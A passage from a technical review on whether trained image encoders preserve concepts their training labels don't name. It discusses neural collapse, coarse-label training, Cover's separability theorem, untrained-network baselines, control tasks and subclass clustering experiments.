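Every alternative objective grouped images with the same label more tightly than ordinary cross-entropy did, and all but squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. Yet ordinary cross-entropy gave the most accurate readouts on most of the other image collections. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between R² and average readout accuracy was −0.93.

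These objectives differ in many ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that packing causes the loss of information. A second experiment varied only the temperature of cosine softmax, a number that rescales the cosines. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 raised R² from 0.236 to 0.770 and lowered the readout for cars from 62.9 to 25.7 per cent. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9 to 77.6 per cent, but it had already reached 77.6 per cent at a temperature of 0.04, where the cars readout was still 45.1 per cent. The additional packing above 0.04 removed information about cars with almost no gain in ImageNet accuracy.

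Pets are the exception in the table, and Kornblith and colleagues have a good explanation, which is that 25 of the 37 breeds in that collection are themselves ImageNet categories. When they relearned the ImageNet categories from 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on, the tightly packed networks did better than the ordinary one. They conclude that the tightly packed networks are "overfit" to the training categories but not to the training images. We would expect this if training discards differences according to the labels.

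Ordinary cross-entropy training, however, produced an R² of only 0.349, far from collapse. In those networks, R² peaked early and then fell, so they moved away from collapse as training went on. Papyan and colleagues trained without cropped or recoloured copies of the images and used only 600 photographs per ImageNet category, which makes it easier to fit every training image perfectly. Long training on a small, fixed set of images may lead to collapse, but many of the encoders that researchers reuse may stop well short of it.

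### Contrastive training with labels

Some objectives push cats and dogs together more directly. Supervised contrastive training draws together all images that share a label, not just altered views of one image. For an image x, a partner x⁺ with the same label and a set of images x⁻ with other labels, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, x⁻)/τ)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two representations, τ is a temperature, and the program averages the loss over all partners. If the only labels are "animal" and "vehicle", every cat is a partner for every dog. The loss falls as s(x, x⁺) rises toward its maximum of 1, which it reaches when the two representations coincide. Ordinary cross-entropy could leave the gap between cats and dogs unchanged if the classifier gave it no weight, but closing the gap always lowers this loss further.

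Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, consider an encoder flexible enough to place images anywhere. The loss is then lowest when all images with the same label sit at one point and these points are equally spaced. They prove that if an encoder reaches this state on its training images, then, given enough data, a simple linear readout will almost never favour the right subclass (the finer category within a label) by a clear margin on new images.

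Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and frogs. They used supervised contrastive training with only the labels "animal" and "vehicle", then fitted a linear readout for the ten categories. The readout got 51.8 per cent right, compared with 77.6 per cent after contrastive training that ignored the labels. With CIFAR-100, where 20 labels cover 100 categories, the gap was much smaller, 56.1 against 60.5 per cent. They suggest that collapse is easier with fewer labels.

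Even with accuracy at 51.8 per cent, some information about the finer categories must have survived the training. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that if ten equally common categories collapse to two points, a readout can name only one category per point, so it can get at most 20 per cent right.

Chen and colleagues also show that stopping the collapse isn't enough. They added a term that pushes apart images with the same label, but the combined loss stays the same if any two such images swap places. Suppose that cats occupy the left half of the animal region and dogs the right half. Shuffling the animals among these positions would make cats and dogs inseparable without changing the loss. Something other than the labels has to keep cats near other cats, such as an encoder that maps similar images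 to nearby points. The altered views of each image also helped, and readout accuracy fell by 35.4 percentage points without them. The complete method, which added a network trained to reconstruct the images, reached 79.1 per cent on CIFAR-10.

### Features that training strengthens and suppresses

Kornblith's and Chen's groups compared trained networks only with one another, so their results can't show whether training removed information that was available in an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) included an untrained baseline. They made synthetic images in which ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours appeared in every combination. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of these features while the other two varied independently of the label, then fitted linear readouts for all three.

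Before training, readouts could identify colour, shape and texture well above chance. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they identified colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. Training made the feature named by the labels easier to read, unless readouts already identified it perfectly. The other two features generally became harder to read but stayed above chance.

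Song and Shmatikov found that race could still be decoded from networks trained on gender labels. In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, unlabelled features could also be decoded above chance, even though training had made them less accessible. Training may have had the same effect on race in Song and Shmatikov's networks.

In a second set of experiments, relevant to the argument from varied images, Hermann and Lampinen made two features predict the label equally well and found that the networks learned mainly one of them. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily each feature could be read before training. The neglected feature sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. When a feature predicted the label only part of the time, training usually made it no easier to read until the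 match reached about 90 per cent.

In a simpler test without images, a network relied more on an easy feature that was right 80 per cent of the time than on a hard one that was right 90 per cent of the time. So a network can rely less on a feature that is useful for the labels than on an easier one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), whose vision experiments follow Hermann and Lampinen's, also treats the order in which a network learns features as a source of bias.

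These results may not apply directly to photographs. Hermann and Lampinen made colour, shape and texture statistically independent, but in photographs an animal's ears, fur and muzzle occur together, so a network that learns one feature gets partial information about the others. They also narrowed AlexNet's last hidden layers in proportion to the number of labels, to 29 units each for the three-feature images, which left little room for information the labels didn't require. The untrained AlexNet also lost information through these layers, so training can't be the only cause of the loss. But the suppression also appeared in ResNet-50 and in AlexNet's convolutional layer, where narrowing can't explain it.

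### New images and earlier layers

Papyan and colleagues measured the spread of training images, but a readout has to work on new ones. Hui and colleagues measured the spread of both training and test images in several networks on five small image collections. They divided the average squared distance of images from their label average by the average squared distance of the label averages from the centre. This ratio fell close to zero for training images in many settings, but it did not become negligible for test images in any of them. They conclude that collapse results mainly from optimisation on the training set.

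Increasing the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images left the training images more spread out and the test images less spread out. This is a serious objection to using collapse as a general account of what encoders discard. However, it doesn't show that unlabelled concepts survive, because the remaining spread among test images could be noise unrelated to cats and dogs.

Another experiment by Hui and colleagues supports the view that training discards information. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell animals from objects on eight CIFAR-10 categories, saved it at several points during training, and retrained the whole network from each point to name all eight categories. The more the network's representations of the training images had collapsed, the lower its accuracy after retraining. They found the same with a smaller network first trained to separate odd from even handwritten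 digits. They did not report results for linear readouts, which had performed much worse than retraining.

Kornblith and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of objective hardly mattered once they retrained their ImageNet networks in full. Average accuracy over the eight collections was between 85.1 and 86.4 per cent for all nine objectives. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) likewise reports that its method matched cross-entropy when the whole network was retrained on new tasks. A network trained on 1,000 labels must preserve far more distinctions than one trained on two, which may explain why Hui's group found lasting damage and the others did not.

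To explain the small effect, Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer with centred kernel alignment. They found that the objective made a consistent difference only in about the last third of the layers, which retraining substantially changes anyway. Earlier layers were highly similar whatever the objective. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar pattern in AlexNet, where the features that training suppressed were easiest to read from the last convolutional layer and became harder to read in the layers after it.

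Collapse also seems to increase with depth. In a small network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues saw the last layer collapse first and most, and the first layer collapse least. They present this as preliminary, and they don't know whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse too. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites findings of weaker collapse in intermediate layers. These results fit Odonnat and colleagues' finding that the last block is not always the best place for a readout.

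Differences between layers may also explain a disagreement about how much collapse harms transfer. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) accepts that collapse can destroy finer categories within a label, but argues that last-layer collapse is compatible with good results when researchers train on a large collection and test on smaller ones. Its evidence includes a 2025 method that enforces collapse at the classification layer and separately controls how far the intermediate layers collapse. It also classes the work of Kornblith and colleagues as a study of finer categories within a label. But they trained on a large collection and tested on smaller ones, the setting in which collapse is supposed to be harmless, and their readouts from the last layer still got worse.

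## The view that the readout, not the training, supplies the concept

Much of the evidence so far comes from readouts, which are themselves trained models. On the third view, a readout can build many concepts from whatever an encoder produces, so its success is weak evidence about the encoder's training.

### How many splits a hyperplane can make

The argument begins with a counting theorem that Thomas Cover, an information theorist, published in 1965. There are 2^N ways to assign N points to two groups. Suppose that the points are in general position in d dimensions, meaning that no d of them happen to lie on one hyperplane through the origin. The number of splits that some hyperplane through the origin can make is then

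2·Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(N−1, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The proof adds one point at a time. Write S(N, d) for the number of separable splits.

1. Every separable split of the N old points stays separable with the new point in at least one of the two groups.
2. Some splits allow the new point in either group. These are the ones that a hyperplane passing exactly through the new point can make, since tilting it slightly puts the point on one side or the other.
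3. Forcing the hyperplane through the new point uses up one dimension, so there are S(N, d−1) such splits.
4. Therefore S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1). Starting from S(1, d) = 2, this gives the formula.

A readout also has an offset, which works like an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The four categories in the plane (cats, dogs, cars and lorries) therefore have N = 4 and d = 3. The formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which matches the number of labellings, out of 16, that a line could separate.

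With 2,048 numbers per image, as in ResNet-50, every split of up to 2,048 images is separable. At 4,096 images, exactly half of all splits are. For N images, the separable share equals the chance of getting at most 2,047 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it drops sharply, from above 99.9 per cent at 3,900 images to below 0.1 per cent at 4,300.

Perfect separation of two or three thousand fitted images is therefore no evidence about the encoder. The same caution applies to newer models. Wei and colleagues searched the layers of a trained vision transformer for boundaries that separate a sample of images without error. If the sample has fewer than twice as many images as the layer has dimensions, such boundaries also exist for more than half of all arbitrary groupings of those images.

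Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR* why fitting is awkward in this regime for language models. They often found the labelled examples nearly separable. Once a boundary separates the examples completely, logistic regression has no best solution, because scaling up all the weights always lowers the loss further. A penalty on large weights fixes this, but its strength affects the result. Over 36 combinations of language model and dataset, choosing the strength on validation data gave held-out accuracies 3.1 points higher, on average, than using a preset strength. The representations were the same in both cases, so we should expect differences of a few points between readouts to reflect the fitting as much as the encoder.

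### A concept built from untrained units

Held-out accuracy only partly answers the counting argument. It shows that the readout found a pattern that holds for new images, but the pattern need not come from the vision model's training.

In the example with two coordinates x and y, no line separates "cat or lorry" from "dog or car". An added unit computes z = max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 for cats and 0 for the other three categories. The boundary −x − y + 4z = 1 now separates the two groups, since the left side is 2 for cats and lorries and 0 for dogs and cars. This boundary would also classify new images correctly if their coordinates were close to those of the old ones.

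This unit did not have to be trained, because almost any unit that is active for some of the four categories and zero for the others would have worked, and a network with random weights has thousands of units. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses random matrix theory to argue that a larger network is more likely to increase the separability of the points passing through it.

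The readout can combine the units in a great many ways. For 1,000 categories and 2,048 numbers per image, it has 2,048,000 weights and 1,000 offsets, about a twelfth as many parameters as ResNet-50's encoder. The readout's parameters are all trained on labels that name the concept.

### Faces and numbers in untrained networks

Some evidence for this view comes from neuroscientists who wanted to know whether a brain could recognise faces before any visual experience. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded more strongly to faces than to the other images. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but at their threshold of 0.001 we would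 expect only about 43 units to pass by chance. The units also responded more strongly to faces in four sets of new images, and more strongly to whole faces than to scrambled ones.

Baek and colleagues then fitted a classifier to detect faces. With 465 face units, it did nearly as well on new images as with all 43,264 units. The classifier learned from only 40 images of faces, so with all the units it could have fitted any grouping of its training images. Only the test on new images therefore counts as evidence.

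The researchers found the face units in the untrained network by comparing responses to images they had already sorted into faces and other things. Picking out 250 of 43,264 units this way is a kind of readout, and the sorting supplied the concept, so finding these units doesn't mean that the untrained network had a concept of faces.

Baek and colleagues also found selective units for only 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, including the gazania, a flower resembling a daisy. Categories whose images formed tighter clusters in the untrained layer tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59. A random network may therefore be enough for objects with a simple, consistent outline but of little use for most others.

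Their training experiment counts against the view that models learn concepts their training labels don't name. Many ImageNet photographs contain faces, but no ImageNet label names them. After ordinary training on ImageNet, the face units were less selective than in the untrained network. Selectivity rose above the untrained level only when the researchers added face images to the training set. After training on 500 categories chosen to contain no recognisable faces, the face units were also worse at detecting faces than in an untrained network. However, these results concern single units. Training may spread information about faces over many units that are not individually selective, and a readout from the whole layer could still use it.

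Research on number-selective units shows why the untrained baseline matters. An earlier team had reported that a network trained on ImageNet developed a sense of number. They showed it 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots or shapes and classed 9.6 per cent of 37,632 units as number-selective, because their responses changed significantly with the number of items but not with the type of display, such as the size or spacing of the dots. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test on the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8 per cent of the units passed. Training on objects was therefore not needed to produce units that pass this test.

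Zhang and Wu go further and argue that the units are an artefact of using too few pictures. The original test had seven pictures for each combination of number and display type. With 20 pictures per combination, the share of units that passed the test in the trained network fell to about 2 per cent, and with 80 it fell to zero.

This second argument is weaker than the first. A unit passes only if display type has no detectable effect on it, and more pictures make smaller effects detectable. A unit that responds strongly to number and very slightly to dot size would pass a test with few pictures and fail one with many. False alarms for number, however, should stay near 1 per cent regardless of how many pictures are used. The decline therefore shows that no unit in the trained network responded to number alone, but many could still carry information about it. Units can be more selective for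 number than this. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained to name the number of items, about 60 per cent of units still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network for visual object recognition* also reports number-selective units before training, a third of which preferred an empty picture. The untrained units' responses varied more than those in the trained network, and their preferred numbers were mostly at the extremes, as we would expect from units that simply respond more, or less, as the number of dots grows. So object training seems to have changed how the network represented number, even if it didn't create the selectivity.

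### Linear readouts of random and trained layers

A readout from a whole layer is a better test of what training adds, because it can combine units. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) trained a network to colour grey photographs. To test whether it had also learned about objects, they fitted linear classifiers for the ImageNet categories on each of its convolutional layers. For comparison, they did the same with AlexNet trained on ImageNet's labels and with AlexNet given random weights.

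*Split-Brain Autoencoders* (2016) gives figures for this test and adds 205 scene categories from the Places collection. These were the accuracies in per cent:

| Convolutional layer | ImageNet categories, random weights | ImageNet categories, trained on ImageNet | Scenes, random weights | Scenes, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 15.7 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 36.3 | 20.3 | 34.8 |
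| 3 | 16.9 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 48.3 | 19.1 | 39.4 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 50.5 | 17.5 | 38.7 |

The random network did far better than guessing, which would give 0.1 per cent on ImageNet and 0.5 per cent on scenes. One reason is the size of the readout. Each image had over 9,000 features, so the readout needed more than nine million weights for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, compared with about 2.3 million in AlexNet's five convolutional layers. The readout was also trained on more than a million labelled images.

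The architecture is another reason. Alain and Bengio's readout from raw pixels got only about 1 per cent of ImageNet images right, although their set-up differed enough to make the comparison rough. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so even random filters respond to edges, textures and patches of colour. Colour seems to have been especially useful. Zhang and colleagues found that using grey images lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points at every layer, in both random and trained networks. For the random network, that is between a third and a half of the accuracy in the table.

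The scene columns test unlabelled concepts, because the trained network had learned ImageNet's labels and not scenes. At each network's best layer, the readout got 20.3 per cent right with random network weights and 39.4 per cent with trained ones. About half of the trained network's score on scenes was available without training the network, so reporting only the 39.4 per cent would give training too much credit.

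Yet the same figures are evidence against the strong version of this view. The readout had the same labels and nearly the same number of weights at every layer, so its capacity cannot explain why the gap between the trained and random-weight networks grew from 7.0 points at the first layer to 21.2 at the fifth. With random weights, accuracy peaked at the second layer and then declined, as each further layer made the scenes harder to read, while in the trained network it rose until the fourth layer. Training must have changed the deeper layers in a way that helped with scenes.

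The gap measures the effect of training as a whole, and the labels may account for only part of it. *Split-Brain Autoencoders* includes a network whose filters came from k-means, which groups similar data without labels. Its fifth layer reached 24.0 per cent on scenes, closing 6.5 points of the 21.2-point gap. But learning from images does not always help. A network trained only to reproduce its input scored 11.5 per cent on the ImageNet categories at the fifth layer, below the random network's 14.1.

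These results all concern linear readouts, but Zhang and colleagues also list results for a much more powerful readout, which consists of all the later layers of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's labels while the early layers stay frozen. With the first two layers frozen at random weights, accuracy was 41.0 per cent, compared with 17.1 per cent for the linear readout from the second random layer. When the first two layers came from a trained network, accuracy was 56.5 per cent. Song and Shmatikov's readout also had hidden layers, which makes the lack of an untrained baseline in their overlearning study more serious.

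The architecture's contribution also depends on the concept. In Hermann and Lampinen's synthetic images, a readout identified colour perfectly before the network had any training, so training could not improve the result. For the ImageNet categories, the best layer of the untrained network reached about a third of the trained network's accuracy. These figures are for AlexNet and do not carry over to current encoders. Siméoni and colleagues' 87.2 per cent on ImageNet came from a vision transformer, which has a weaker built-in preference for local patterns than AlexNet and produces a different number of features.

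### Control tasks

An untrained baseline keeps the labels and changes the encoder. Another test keeps the encoder and changes the labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed it in 2019 for research on language, where readouts predict properties such as a word's part of speech. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. Nothing about grammar or meaning helps to predict these labels, so a readout can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They define selectivity as

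selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A readout with high accuracy and low selectivity may owe its success to memorising words.

The method needs some adjustment for images because test photographs, unlike words, don't also appear in the training data. If we labeled each photograph at random, even the most powerful readout would perform at chance on the test images, and every real concept would look highly selective. We can instead assign random labels to finer categories, which do recur. To test a readout for "animal" against "vehicle", we could toss a coin to choose the label for all images of each kind of animal or vehicle, then test on new images of the same kinds.

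In the example with two coordinates, the coin tosses might put cats and cars in one group and dogs and lorries in the other. The second coordinate separates these groups perfectly. The readout would score 100 per cent on both the real task and the control, so its selectivity would be zero. Its success with "animal" would show that the encoder keeps the four categories apart, but not that it places cats closer to dogs than to cars.

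However, an encoder can have low selectivity because it separates categories well. If it puts each of 100 kinds of animal and vehicle in its own tight cluster in 2,048 dimensions, then by Cover's theorem a hyperplane can separate the clusters into any two groups. The control accuracy would therefore be close to 100 per cent. An encoder that mixed up the animals would make the control task harder and could get a higher selectivity, even though it had preserved less information. For images, selectivity is thus a better test of whether an encoder groups categories under a broader concept than of whether it tells them apart.

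Researchers can also make memorising useless by giving the readout only a few labelled images, as in few-shot learning, or by testing it on categories left out of the fitting. If a readout fitted on cats, dogs, cars and lorries also classifies horses as animals and buses as vehicles, it can't have done so by memorising the four original categories. The encoder must have placed horses on the animals' side of the boundary, though researchers would still need an untrained baseline to show that training put them there.

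## Whether categories inside one training label stay apart

The most direct test of the three views is to train a model with several categories under one label, such as cats and dogs both labeled "animal". The views differ on whether cats and dogs stay apart during training, draw together, or are nearly as separable in an untrained encoder. If the readout supplies the concept, the separation should also disappear when the readout doesn't use the finer labels.

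A short calculation shows what a coarse label leaves out. Suppose a model trained on fine labels gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.72 for "dog" and 0.18 for "cat". Its probability for "animal" is then 0.90, and its probability for "dog", given that the picture shows an animal, is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so

−log 0.72 = −log 0.90 − log 0.80

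or 0.33 = 0.11 + 0.22. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) gives the general form, in which the fine loss equals the coarse loss plus an intra-class loss. Training on coarse labels drops the intra-class loss, the only term that rewards telling dogs from cats. Any separation that remains must come from the images, the architecture or the way the network happens to reach a low coarse loss.

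### CIFAR-10 with five labels

Yang and colleagues merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into five labels without regard to meaning. The labels paired airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on these labels for about 350 passes through the images, well after it had stopped making training errors. By the usual measures the network had collapsed: NC1 was close to zero, and the five label averages were almost equally spaced.

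They then tried to recover the ten original categories from the last layer without using the original labels.

1. For each of the five labels, they mapped the representations of its training images onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours near.
2. They split each map into two clusters with k-means, which gave ten groups in all.
3. They fitted a linear readout on the full representations, with the ten groups as its labels.
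4. They tested the readout on new images, trying every way of matching groups to original categories and reporting the best.

The readout classified more than 93 per cent of the test images correctly, close to the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels and of a readout fitted with the true labels. If each pair of categories had fully collapsed to one point, no readout could have exceeded 50 per cent. Choosing the best matching hardly inflates the result, because with 2,000 test images per label, a random split would score only about 51 per cent.

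This is good evidence against the third view, because the researchers used the original labels only to match and score the groups. They did supply one piece of information, that each label contained two categories. They reported no untrained baseline, but random networks are unlikely to come near 93 per cent this way, since they did much worse than trained ones even when readouts had the true labels.

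This result could occur even if the gap between planes and dogs was tiny, because t-SNE adjusts to the local spacing of the points and can display a tiny gap as clearly as a wide one. A linear readout can also use a tiny gap. To measure the gaps, Yang and colleagues computed the average squared distance between the representations of every pair of original categories at several points in training. Early on, images of the same original category had already drawn together, while planes and dogs were still well apart. Categories that shared a label moved closer to each other later, but at the end they were still further apart than images within one category. The difference was still visible after 1,000 passes.

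The first two views are therefore both partly right about this network. The labels didn't require a gap between categories inside one label, and training shrank it, but it remained after any normal amount of training.

A reverse experiment produced the same order of events. Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 category at random into two labels, giving 20 labels in total, with no systematic visual difference between the two halves of a category. The representations first formed ten clusters, following the images. They later moved towards 20, although the ten original categories remained recognisable. An encoder from early in training may therefore reflect the images more than the labels, even if it classifies less accurately.

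### A theorem about merged clusters

Yang and colleagues also proved that separation can survive in a simple setting. The inputs are points x = μ + ξ, where μ is one of four cluster centres and ξ is random noise. The centres are all at right angles to one another and have the same length τ. Clusters 1 and 2 share the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 share the label −1. The network has one hidden layer and computes

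f(x) = Σ_r σ(w_r·x)

where each hidden unit r has trainable weights w_r. The outputs of the hidden units form the representation h(x), and σ(z) = z³/3 for inputs between −1 and 1. After gradient descent, with high probability,

‖h(x₁) − h(x₁′)‖ ≪ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

for any x₁ and x₁′ from cluster 1 and any x₂ from cluster 2. Points from the same cluster are much closer together than points from two clusters with the same label.

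The network gives clusters 1 and 2 the same label, +1, but largely through different hidden units, because of how those units grow in training. A unit's alignment with the centre μ of either cluster is ζ = w_r·μ. The slope of σ is z², so each training step changes ζ by about ητ²ζ²/8, where η is the step size. If ζ starts positive, it grows at an increasing rate, and if it starts negative, it drifts towards zero. Because the two centres are at right angles, a unit's random starting alignments with them are independent. About a quarter of the units therefore start positive for cluster 1 and negative for cluster 2, and training makes them respond mainly to cluster 1. Another quarter start the other way round and come to respond mainly to cluster 2.

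The theorem applies only if the noise is much shorter than the centres, which means the clusters are already well separated before training. It also requires far fewer examples than the cube root of the number of input dimensions, or far fewer than 100 examples for a million dimensions. The proof includes no weight decay and is limited to a stage of training in which the units' inputs remain small. It explains how separation can arise but does not cover the late phase in which collapse occurs.

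Simulations under looser conditions used eight clusters merged in pairs, with each pair sharing a label. Merged clusters stayed further apart, relative to their own spread, when the input or the hidden layer had more dimensions. Weight decay made no difference. In the free-variable model of collapse, by contrast, a penalty on the size of the representations pulled merged categories together. But the simulations with eight clusters ran for only 1,000 steps, which may be too few for a weak pull to have a noticeable effect.

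### Labels whose members look alike

A network can hardly recognise "airplane or dog" without recognising airplanes and dogs separately, because no visual feature is common to both and absent from cats, ships and the rest. The final classifier adds up weighted numbers, so the encoder can produce some numbers that respond to planes and others that respond to dogs, and the classifier can combine them. In this sense the five labels do require the ten categories, at least until the last layer. The 93 per cent is strong evidence that collapse was incomplete, but weaker evidence that networks learn concepts their labels don't require.

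CIFAR-100 is a harder test because its 100 categories are grouped into 20 natural superclasses of five similar members each. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these 20 labels and mapped its last layer with t-SNE. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed, but were apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, while the three other invertebrates under their label were more distinct. When the researchers grouped the 100 categories at random instead, the categories within each label separated much better.

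Categories that overlap in these two-dimensional maps may be partly separable in the full representation, so the maps probably understate how well a readout could distinguish them. After Chen and colleagues trained on the 20 coarse CIFAR-100 labels, their readout for the 100 categories was far more accurate than the 20 per cent possible if the categories within each label had become indistinguishable.

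The kind of label may also help explain why Chen's group recovered the ten CIFAR-10 categories much less accurately than Yang's. Chen's group trained with the labels "animal" and "vehicle", which each combine categories that look alike. But it also used fewer labels and a different loss, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference mattered.

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of natural labels that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Yang's theorem. In its model, an image is a set of patches. Some carry a feature common to the whole superclass, such as the shape of a cat's ears, others carry a feature specific to the subclass, such as the fur of a particular breed, and the rest are noise. The common feature appears in every ordinary image of the superclass, but each specific feature appears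 in only a fraction of them. Hong and colleagues prove that a network trained on coarse labels learns only the common features well, whereas a network trained on fine labels learns both.

The test of this is accuracy on hard images, which lack the common feature. Even when both networks are scored on the coarse labels, the coarsely trained network keeps making errors on these images, while the finely trained network's error rate approaches zero as the input dimension grows.

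The two theorems differ mainly in what the merged categories have in common. Yang's clusters share no feature, so the network has to respond to each separately, whereas Hong's subclasses share a feature that is enough to predict the label, so the network can neglect their other features. CIFAR-100 fits both theorems, since random superclasses resemble Yang's case and natural ones are closer to Hong's. Real categories lie somewhere between, as with bicycles and buses, which share wheels but not much else.

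Hong and colleagues also trained versions of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the full ImageNet collection with labels merged to different degrees. They then retrained each version on the 1,000 standard categories. Versions that had started with more labels were more accurate, so the finer labels evidently taught the network something extra. But because the network was retrained, the experiment doesn't show how far merged categories had stayed apart in the encoder before retraining.

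### Coarse labels on ImageNet

*What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) merged ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 127 by moving up WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. It trained AlexNet from scratch on the 127 labels, then identified the finer category of each image from its nearest neighbour in a late hidden layer. Accuracy was only about 15 per cent lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 categories.

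Of the 127 training labels, 65 were original ImageNet categories. The researchers tested only the other 935 categories, which were grouped under the remaining 62 labels, about 15 per label, so the network had plenty of chances to confuse them. Nearest-neighbour classification uses the finer labels of the reference images but fits no weights, so it has much less scope than a linear readout to learn a concept that the network lacks.

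Networks trained on the coarse labels also did well when Huh, Agrawal and Efros retrained them for other tasks. On the 397 scene categories of SUN, a network first trained on ImageNet with 1,000 labels reached 52.2 per cent accuracy, and one trained with 127 labels reached 48.7 per cent. In an earlier study, a network that started from random weights reached 35.7 per cent. Training with the coarse labels therefore gave 13.0 of the 16.5 points gained by training with all 1,000, though some of that gain would come from the photographs, whatever their labels.

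The result changes when there are far fewer labels. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reduced ImageNet's 1,000 categories to 11 labels and compared training on those labels with instance classification, which treats each photograph as its own category. After instance classification, an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same original category 42.8 per cent of the time. Training on the 11 labels alone did worse. Combining the two objectives raised the figure to 51.4 per cent, so the coarse labels helped when used with an objective that kept individual images apart.

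The studies with 127 and 11 labels used different methods and measures, so comparing them doesn't show how separability changes as labels get coarser. A dataset with many levels of labels would suit that better. *Grafit* (2020) uses one, iNaturalist 2018, whose seven levels run from 6 kingdoms to 8,142 species. More recent work, such as *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (2025), still trains an encoder on broad categories and then fits a classifier for the finer ones on a few examples.

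### Hidden categories found by clustering

A medical classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on a rare kind of case that nobody labelled. To address this, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, trained a network on the coarse labels and clustered its last-layer representations within each label. They then trained a new network to do well on the cluster where it performed worst. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they used an automatic criterion to choose the number of clusters.

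The table gives the precision and recall, in per cent, of the cluster closest to each hidden category. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the category, and recall is the share of the category that falls in the cluster.

| Training labels | Hidden category | Share of its label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits below 5, or 5 and above | The digit 8, made rare | 1.2 | 54 | 74 |
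| Land bird or water bird | Water birds on land | 5 | 19 | 91 |
| Land bird or water bird | Land birds on water | 5 | 33 | 93 |
| Benign or malignant skin lesion | Benign, no coloured patch in the picture | 48 | 99 | 59 |
| Blond or not blond | Blond men | 6 | 14 | 88 |

All the clusters did better than chance, but several were far from pure. Six in seven of the faces in the "blond men" cluster were not of blond men. When the researchers instead clustered the representations of BiT, an encoder pretrained on a very large image collection, 93 per cent of the faces in that cluster were of blond men, and it included 68 per cent of all the blond men. So the photographs contained a clear difference that the network trained on hair colour had mostly failed to preserve or had never learned. But on the other image collections, the final classifiers were better when the clusters came from the network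 trained on the task.

In the bird and skin lesion datasets, the hidden attribute also helped to predict the label, so learning it would help a network classify the images even though the attribute itself was unlabelled. Researchers had put 95 per cent of the birds on the matching background. Coloured patches appeared in about half of the benign lesion images and made those images very easy to classify.

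Clustering also found groups that the researchers had not been looking for. In 70 per cent of runs, the benign lesions without a patch split into smaller clusters. At least 77 per cent of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7 per cent in each of the others. The training labels did not indicate which lesions doctors had found difficult.

Sohoni and colleagues explain that if two categories within a label had the same distribution in a network's last layer, the final classifier would make errors on both at the same rate, so a category with a higher error rate must be partly separable. On the face photographs, ordinary training gave 95.7 per cent accuracy overall but only 40.3 per cent on the worst group. Suppose that this group is blond men and that the network classifies 95 per cent of blond women correctly. Calling every misclassified blond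 person a man would then correctly identify about 60 per cent of the men and mislabel 5 per cent of the women. The network's decision boundary would therefore already be a linear readout for sex among blond people, with a balanced accuracy of about 77 per cent.

When categories inside one training label separate because the model fails at its training task, the separation is weak evidence that the model learned more concepts than its labels require. Yang's experiment is more informative, because the merged categories separated even though the model was equally accurate on them.

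### Differences between architectures

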